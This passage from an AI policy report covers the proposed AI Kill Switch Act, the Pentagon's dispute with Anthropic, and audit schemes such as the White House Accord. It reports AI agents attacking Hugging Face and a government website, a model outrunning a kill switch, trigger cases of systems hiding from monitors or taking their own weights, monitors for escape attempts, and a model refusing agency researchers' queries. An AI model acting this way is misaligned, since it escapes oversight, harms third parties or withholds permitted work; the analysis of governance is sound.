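- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
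- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

The list does not include jailbreaks by users. The department could probably act if a jailbroken model caused $100 million in damage that its developer never intended, but not if researchers had only shown that a jailbreak was possible. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' press release, claims that the bill addresses the problems in the Fable 5 case, including insufficient guardrails, but the bill's text gives that claim little support.

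The exemption for tests may also exclude the July attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began the attack during an internal evaluation, with a model OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's computers. The bill defines red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". The exemption would be clearer if it ended when a system leaves its test environment.

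An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the department would then check its compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

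A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for breaking the law's other rules. Over 18 days, the length of time the controls on Fable 5 lasted, the maximum fine would total $360 million. The maximum daily fine is almost 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, paying the fine might cost less than obeying the order. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which a large company would find harder to ignore.

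| | Commerce's order of June 2026 | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Breach of duties or systemic risk | Listed incidents outside testing |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | European Commission | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Users affected | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | Users in the EU | Depends on the order |
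| Milder options | List of approved users, after two weeks | Risk reduction or restricted sale | Fewer users or suspended accounts |
| Penalties | Civil and criminal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $20 million a day |

### Is a kill switch a security risk?

*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, compares the required shutdown ability to a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers can also use. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. The article accepts that the chip exposed private messages, while a kill switch can only take a service away. But as banks and power companies come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt many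 of them at once.

Supporters can reply that the switch would stay with the company. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers. Developers that host their own models can already shut them down, as Anthropic showed when it disabled two of its models within hours. The law would therefore create little new danger for these companies, though they would still have to protect the controls, for example by requiring two employees to approve a shutdown. The bill would also require the department to consider backup systems and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules.

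CyberScoop's article also warns that foreign governments may avoid American AI if US law requires a remote shutdown switch. Some European lawmakers already drew that conclusion in June, when no such law existed. A statute with clear triggers might reassure them a little. But the bill would not repeal the Commerce Department's existing powers, so the government could still send another export-control letter over a jailbreak outside the bill's triggers.

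The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though with more influence because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus. Democrats will also control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto.

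## When the government wants fewer limits than the developer

In the disputes over withdrawing models, governments wanted tighter limits than developers did. But a government that buys a model may want looser limits, and it can use its purchasing power to get them. In early 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut off its business with federal agencies and defence contractors.

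### How a buyer can press a developer

A government can set conditions in its own contracts and buy elsewhere if a developer refuses them. It can also threaten the developer's sales to other customers. The US government can invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

These methods put very different amounts of pressure on a developer. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year. Anthropic later estimated that the government's full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the full set would cost Anthropic at least 20 times as much that year as losing the agreement alone. A developer willing to give up one contract to keep a limit might still drop the limit when threatened with a loss that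 large.

### The talks and the two limits

The most detailed public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote after reading both sides' evidence. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision).

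These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. While the limits were in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

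Dario Amodei exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, until early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. He saw this as a demand for a role in military decisions, while Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions fit the proposal, and a commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to it.

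Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as too dangerous to use, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without the limits.

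Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### From the president's order to the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He said the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

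Some agencies blocked Claude that day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Michael had given the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, in which he called Anthropic hostile and warned that it might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Yet on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The email makes more sense if officials wanted the designation as a way to win better terms or punish the company than if they feared sabotage.

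### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

When an agency declines to buy from a company, the company can still compete for other government work and sell to the agency's contractors. A designation can also exclude the company from those contractors' work for the agency. Notice & Comment, a law blog, contrasts the Pentagon's choice of a designation with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

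Hegseth used two laws. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. It lets the Pentagon skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor, but only after finding in writing that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar interference by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

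| Measure | Whose use of Claude it affects | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | The agency's own | Both courts leave the Pentagon free to do this |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers to national security systems, for that work | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 Act | The Pentagon, and contractors on work for it | In force |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Every military contractor, even on civilian work | Blocked; the government concedes it had no statutory basis |
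| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |

The Justice Department described the Section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had described his ban. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It said they could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

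Over 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Mondaq explains that the 2018 Act requires contractors to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. A cautious contractor may remove them earlier, particularly if a competing model does the job almost as well.

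### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each law. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

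On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it publicly, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage under Section 3252. By then, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

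The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. It also argued that it would have rated the risk the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this argument, partly because Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable judgement of risk, not evidence of bad motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the Act also required malicious intent.

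The difference between the laws explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that it was because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Steptoe lists two pieces of evidence behind the majority's view of the risk. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin's order makes both look less serious. In it, she describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and says Anthropic helped fix the problem. She also describes an Anthropic executive questioning Claude's use in an operation, apparently the same episode, but says Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the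 company had no objection.

The majority had a better argument about training. Unlike a contract term, a refusal learned in training can stop a model in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, which should catch common refusals but may miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The Pentagon would need to test about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance.

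However, any developer's model might hide its refusals, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The danger is therefore a good reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly, but a weak reason to exclude only Anthropic's.

The Pentagon also used the company's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The phase-out period allowed some continued use, and Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model a "separate national security moment" because it is good at finding and repairing software flaws. Even so, the continued use makes it harder to believe that officials expected sabotage.

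On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

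Michael told CNBC the same day that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, work that many defence contractors do. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits in Lin's order. He may have meant restrictions that Anthropic had offered to drop, or he may have been reading the limit on autonomous warfare very broadly.

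### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow?

The government's case rests on democratic accountability and military reliability:

1. Elected officials, acting within the law, are responsible for military decisions, and voters can remove them.
2. Voters can't remove a company's executives.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from those officials.
4. The military can't rely on a tool if its supplier may object to how it is used.
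5. A supplier should therefore allow every lawful use or stay out of military work.

Thayer (2026) defends a similar position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he does not accept that it may keep control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on.

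The strongest objection is that the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. Congress may never have considered whether to allow that, so "lawful" may only mean that nobody has banned it yet. The executive is also the first to judge what is lawful, and secrecy can prevent courts from reviewing that judgement. Supporters of the government can reply that Congress, not a company, should fill the gap. But even if their whole argument succeeds, it supports buying from another developer. Anthropic had offered to leave, so the argument does not justify punishing it as well.

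Anthropic's case starts from its knowledge of the model and its freedom to choose what it sells:

1. A developer's tests show it where its model is likely to fail.
2. Anthropic judges that Claude can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and mistakes could kill people.
3. It thinks mass surveillance of Americans is wrong even where the law has not caught up.
4. A buyer who knows a supplier's terms in advance can go elsewhere.
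5. Anthropic may therefore refuse to supply Claude for these uses.

The strongest objection is to the fourth premise, because a buyer that depends on a product can't easily switch to another. By February, the Pentagon and its contractors had built Claude into systems that they expected to take months to replace. If only three developers made the best models and all three had the same limit, that limit would work much like a law that nobody had voted for. Another developer might use the same freedom to set limits to stop the military from helping a particular ally.

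Anthropic can answer that its limits were in the terms from the start. A buyer can also protect itself by requiring long notice before a supplier changes its terms and by keeping a second supplier ready.

The two limits need different solutions. Tests can partly answer whether Claude is reliable enough for a particular weapon, so the parties could have agreed to reconsider that limit if a later model passed. Congress is better placed than either party to decide how much surveillance of Americans is acceptable, which tests can't settle. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have changed little in the short term, and the dispute was mainly about who would decide on these uses later.

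### What the June memorandum asks of suppliers

Three months after the designation, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the June memorandum described earlier on giving national security staff broad access to the most advanced models. Under the memorandum, the systems that agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and comply with law, government policies and guidance.

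The memorandum also tells the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support.

These are instructions to agencies, so they affect suppliers mainly through contracts and requests for cooperation. A developer that wants national security business should expect to offer its best models, show that they behave predictably and help protect them. The passages quoted by the Congressional Research Service do not require suppliers to allow all lawful uses, but Hegseth's January order does. That order is government policy, which officials can change without asking Congress.

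Either side of the dispute could cite the required qualities. The Pentagon might argue that a model trained to refuse some lawful requests is not controllable. A developer might argue that a model that makes too many mistakes to choose targets is not reliable, so the agency should keep it out of autonomous weapons.

### If a rival supplies the same capability

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

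None of this evidence shows exactly what OpenAI accepted. Hegseth wanted to put pressure on Anthropic, Amodei was criticising a competitor, and Lin's order does not reproduce OpenAI's contract. The January order suggests that new contracts should allow any lawful use, but developers could still have technical safeguards under such a clause. Without the contracts, it isn't possible to tell whether other developers gave up the two limits or protected them in another way. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

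The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the use of Claude than Anthropic did, and it used its purchasing power to get its way. Unlike in the two-sided contest described earlier, a rival developer could decide the result. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon without limits and 90 with them, while a rival's model without limits is worth 80. If Anthropic keeps its limits, the Pentagon does best to accept them. If the rival's model improves to 95, the Pentagon does better by switching. Anthropic then avoids taking part in uses it opposes, but its limits no longer prevent them.

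The limits would still have an effect if other developers insisted on them too, or if Congress wrote them into law for every supplier.

A designation is also harder to justify if rivals offer the same capability, because Hegseth could have bought it from them instead. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, and that the audience was presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. If no rival had a comparable model, a designation would have deprived the Pentagon of a tool it needed, so the Pentagon would have had more reason to compromise or to use the Defense Production Act.

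The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for other developers to keep limits that the Pentagon dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to use the 2018 Act against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that this could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Some developers may now leave such limits out of their first offer, which would give the Pentagon the terms it wants without threatening them.

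## Auditors, shared standards and the White House Accord

A buyer such as the Pentagon can read its contract, but most of a developer's safety controls operate inside the company, where outsiders can't see whether they work. One solution is for the developer to keep running the controls and for someone else to check them. Six companies promised to do this in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September 2026. State lawmakers and the EU have designed their own checks. The value of a check depends on who writes the standard, who picks and pays the checker, who sees the findings, and what happens when a company fails.

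### The four commitments

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that every company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
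2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

A failed kill switch shows how the layers might work together. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, reports that on 20 September an automated switch did not stop a model, which ran for more than two hours until engineers shut it down by hand. The switch belongs to the first layer. An internal team could have tested it in regular drills, and an external auditor could have run an unannounced one. The board committee would then have heard about any failure and could have asked when staff would repair it.

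The fourth layer matters most when managers already know about a problem and have reasons to ignore it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that warnings from OpenAI staff about cybersecurity went unheeded months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. A committee that hears directly from auditors gives such warnings a second way to reach the company's leaders. But the signatories did not agree on what a committee must do when it receives one.

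The Accord has no penalties and no government supervisor. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also points out that the Accord doesn't set qualifications, independence tests or methods for auditors, or require their reports to be published. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replied that securities law and other existing laws would punish companies that ignored their auditors' findings. Safety advocates told Reuters that those laws apply only after harm has occurred, The Standard reported.

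Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). None of the four layers gives one company a role in checking another. Elon Musk has suggested an arrangement closer to Trump's description, with competing developers testing one another's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find flaws and a strong motive to look for them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate and might learn commercial secrets.

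Commentators disagree mostly about what the Accord will lead to. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations saw it as an attempt to look responsive without giving up the administration's opposition to regulation. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

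An earlier set of voluntary safety commitments gives some idea of what to expect. Leading AI companies made them to President Biden in July 2023, and others joined later. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that by late 2024 the companies had made some progress on attacking their own models in tests and on protecting themselves from intruders. They had more left to do on telling the public what their systems could do and on giving outsiders a way to report problems. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments under Trump, only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

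The 2023 commitments may not have caused the progress, since the companies had their own reasons to improve security. But the pattern matters for the Accord. Internal work went better than outside scrutiny, so the first two layers are the ones companies are most likely to complete without pressure.

### The dates set in December

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December 2026, and the White House then announced the first deadlines. CNA, which carried Reuters' summary, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from a Russian state news agency that quotes more of the statement, together give these dates:

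| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor their models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

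The auditor may start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. This could be useful if the company asks the auditor for advice on the standard, but the auditor would then be checking rules it had helped write. A board committee that first meets by 31 January will have an auditor who started a few weeks earlier and a standard that may be days old, so it will probably review plans more than results.

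The phrase "minimum internal standards" leaves open whether the six companies will share one minimum or each write their own. In the Accord itself, they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which suggests they want at least some common rules. As explained earlier, such meetings are fairly safe under competition law if the companies keep to technical subjects.

Common rules could still be weak. Suppose the six companies must set the minimum share of escape attempts a monitor has to catch, and the highest standards they would accept are 70%, 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99%. If all six have to agree, the standard will be 70%, but if four votes are enough, it can be 85%. The signatories have not published any voting rule, and a company that lost a vote could leave.

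The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 to work on frontier model safety, would be an obvious host for these meetings. Neither CNA's summary of the December statement nor Sputnik's longer quotation mentions the Forum, so any formal role for it under the Accord is unconfirmed.

### What an audit can show

Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". This tests the company against its own intentions, so the result depends on how demanding those intentions are.

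Suppose company A designs a monitor to catch half of all escape attempts by its agents, and company B designs one to catch 99%. The auditor simulates 1,000 attempts at each company. A's monitor catches 520 and B's catches 970. A passes and B fails, even though A's monitor missed 480 attempts and B's missed 30.

An auditor can avoid this perverse result by also judging whether the company aimed high enough. That requires an outside standard, so the argument over who writes standards matters a great deal for audits. Without such a standard, an auditor can still catch a company that breaks its promises, which is useful when the company has published them, as California's SB 53 requires large developers to do.

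Timing is another difficulty, because an auditor who visits once a year can examine the company's procedures but not every model. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 84 days after Mythos 5. At that rate, a company would release about four versions between annual audits. An auditor could partly make up for this by checking the release procedure: who has to approve a model, which tests come first, and whether anyone has ever stopped a release.

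### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded outside evaluators, the first step in Dario Amodei's plan. Because these evaluators would have permanent access, they could continue their work in the months between audits.

An embedded evaluator can see what a visiting auditor would miss. Suppose managers cut a planned four-week safety test to one week because a competitor is about to release a model. The final report may describe the shorter test accurately without mentioning the original plan. An evaluator who could read the internal messages would know about the change as it happened and could ask why.

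Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to share the company's view of which risks are normal, or may go easy on people they like. Companies could limit this by rotating evaluators between developers, but each move would raise new worries about trade secrets.

The value of the promise will depend on the terms of access. If the company can end the arrangement at will and forbid the evaluators to discuss it, the evaluators can do little more than try to persuade the company. If they may announce that they have left and why, the company has to consider how customers and investors would react. The evaluators also need permission to return and check fixes, which METR and Redwood Research had not done when they reported on OpenAI's systems in October.

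Payment from developers matters less if evaluators have other income. METR, a non-profit organisation, has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has accepted free model access and computing credits, and it still depends on developers for that access.

### A standards body run by developers

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. OpenAI then said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. OpenAI's statement confirms that it supports the plan, but none of the three companies appears to have announced that the body exists.

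The other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

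According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article that relays The Information's reporting, the White House first considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order. It dropped the idea after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

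SAFA would accredit auditors, support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the job.

The comparison with FINRA leaves out that FINRA's power comes from US law, which requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its rules. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, but a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership.

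Governments outside the US have begun to support common standards. In November 2026, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody has explained how to enforce the commitments.

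### Audits in state and federal law

A legislature can solve the membership problem by requiring audits or by rewarding developers that volunteer for them. California has considered rules for both audits and auditors. The Standard reported that in September 2026 California enacted the first state law governing how independent auditors evaluate AI products. The Standard did not name the bill, and two California bills deal with the subject.

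SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to volunteer. But they could also have chosen the organisation with the easiest standards. If one organisation required 500 hours of testing and another required 50 for the same certificate, most developers would have preferred the second. The attorney general would have had to notice the difference and withdraw the second organisation's licence.

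The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it harder for a discredited auditor to find new clients, but it does not set safety requirements for developers' models.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits of large developers. The proposed FRONTIER Act would introduce independent verification at the federal level. A fixed annual schedule stops a developer from putting off an audit whenever a release is near. As Mythos shows, however, annual audits need some way to cover models that the developer releases between audits.

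Australia plans to go further. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would make independent evaluation compulsory for frontier AI companies operating there, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". It acted after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that there is not yet a draft law, a start date or a threshold for deciding which companies are covered.

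### The EU Code of Practice

In the EU, companies write their own safety frameworks but a regulator supervises them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties under the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

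Under the safety chapter, a developer of a model with systemic risk first writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office. The framework defines levels of risk, sets out which are acceptable and describes the safeguards for each level. Before putting a model on the EU market, the developer also gives the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The developer must normally also bring in qualified independent evaluators. It doesn't have to if the model is as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception is sensible while there are few qualified evaluators, but it could become a loophole if developers describe the job so narrowly that nobody qualifies.

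The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under the Accord, but here a public body sees the reasoning and can use the enforcement powers described earlier if it disagrees. This works only if the AI Office has enough specialists to spot a weak argument in a long report from a company that knows its model far better.

The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who picks and pays the checker | Who sees the findings | What follows a failure |
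|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Each company, perhaps with shared minimums | The company | The board committee; no duty to publish | The committee should make sure of repairs; no penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, through its own promises | The company picks; payment may vary | The evaluators and the company; publication depends on the terms | The company decides what to do |
| SAFA (planned) | The standards body | Developers, probably, from accredited auditors | Undecided | Undecided |
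| SB 813 (2025 form) | Private organisations with a state licence | The developer chooses and pays an organisation | The organisation, with reports to the state | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |
| EU Code of Practice | Experts wrote the code; each company writes its framework | The developer, for outside evaluators; the public pays for the AI Office | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | Required changes, restrictions or fines |
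| Australia's plan | The government | Undecided | The regulator, probably | Penalties, not yet specified |

In most of these arrangements, the developer hires the person who is supposed to find fault with it.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

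The researchers studied 473 factories over two years and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules. Under these rules, auditors were randomly assigned to factories, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at about 59%. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

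The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. A simple model helps to explain why the combination worked. Suppose that losing a client would cost an auditor V in future profit, and that an honest bad report raises the chance of losing the client by r. A false report has a chance q of discovery, which would cost the auditor P. Honesty pays when:

q × P > r × V

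If V is $5 million and r is 60%, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. With a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty must be more than $60 million to keep the auditor honest. Many small audit firms aren't worth that much, so they couldn't pay a large enough fine. If repeat checks raise the chance of discovery to 30%, a penalty of just over $10 million is enough. If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, r falls to zero and even a small penalty is enough.

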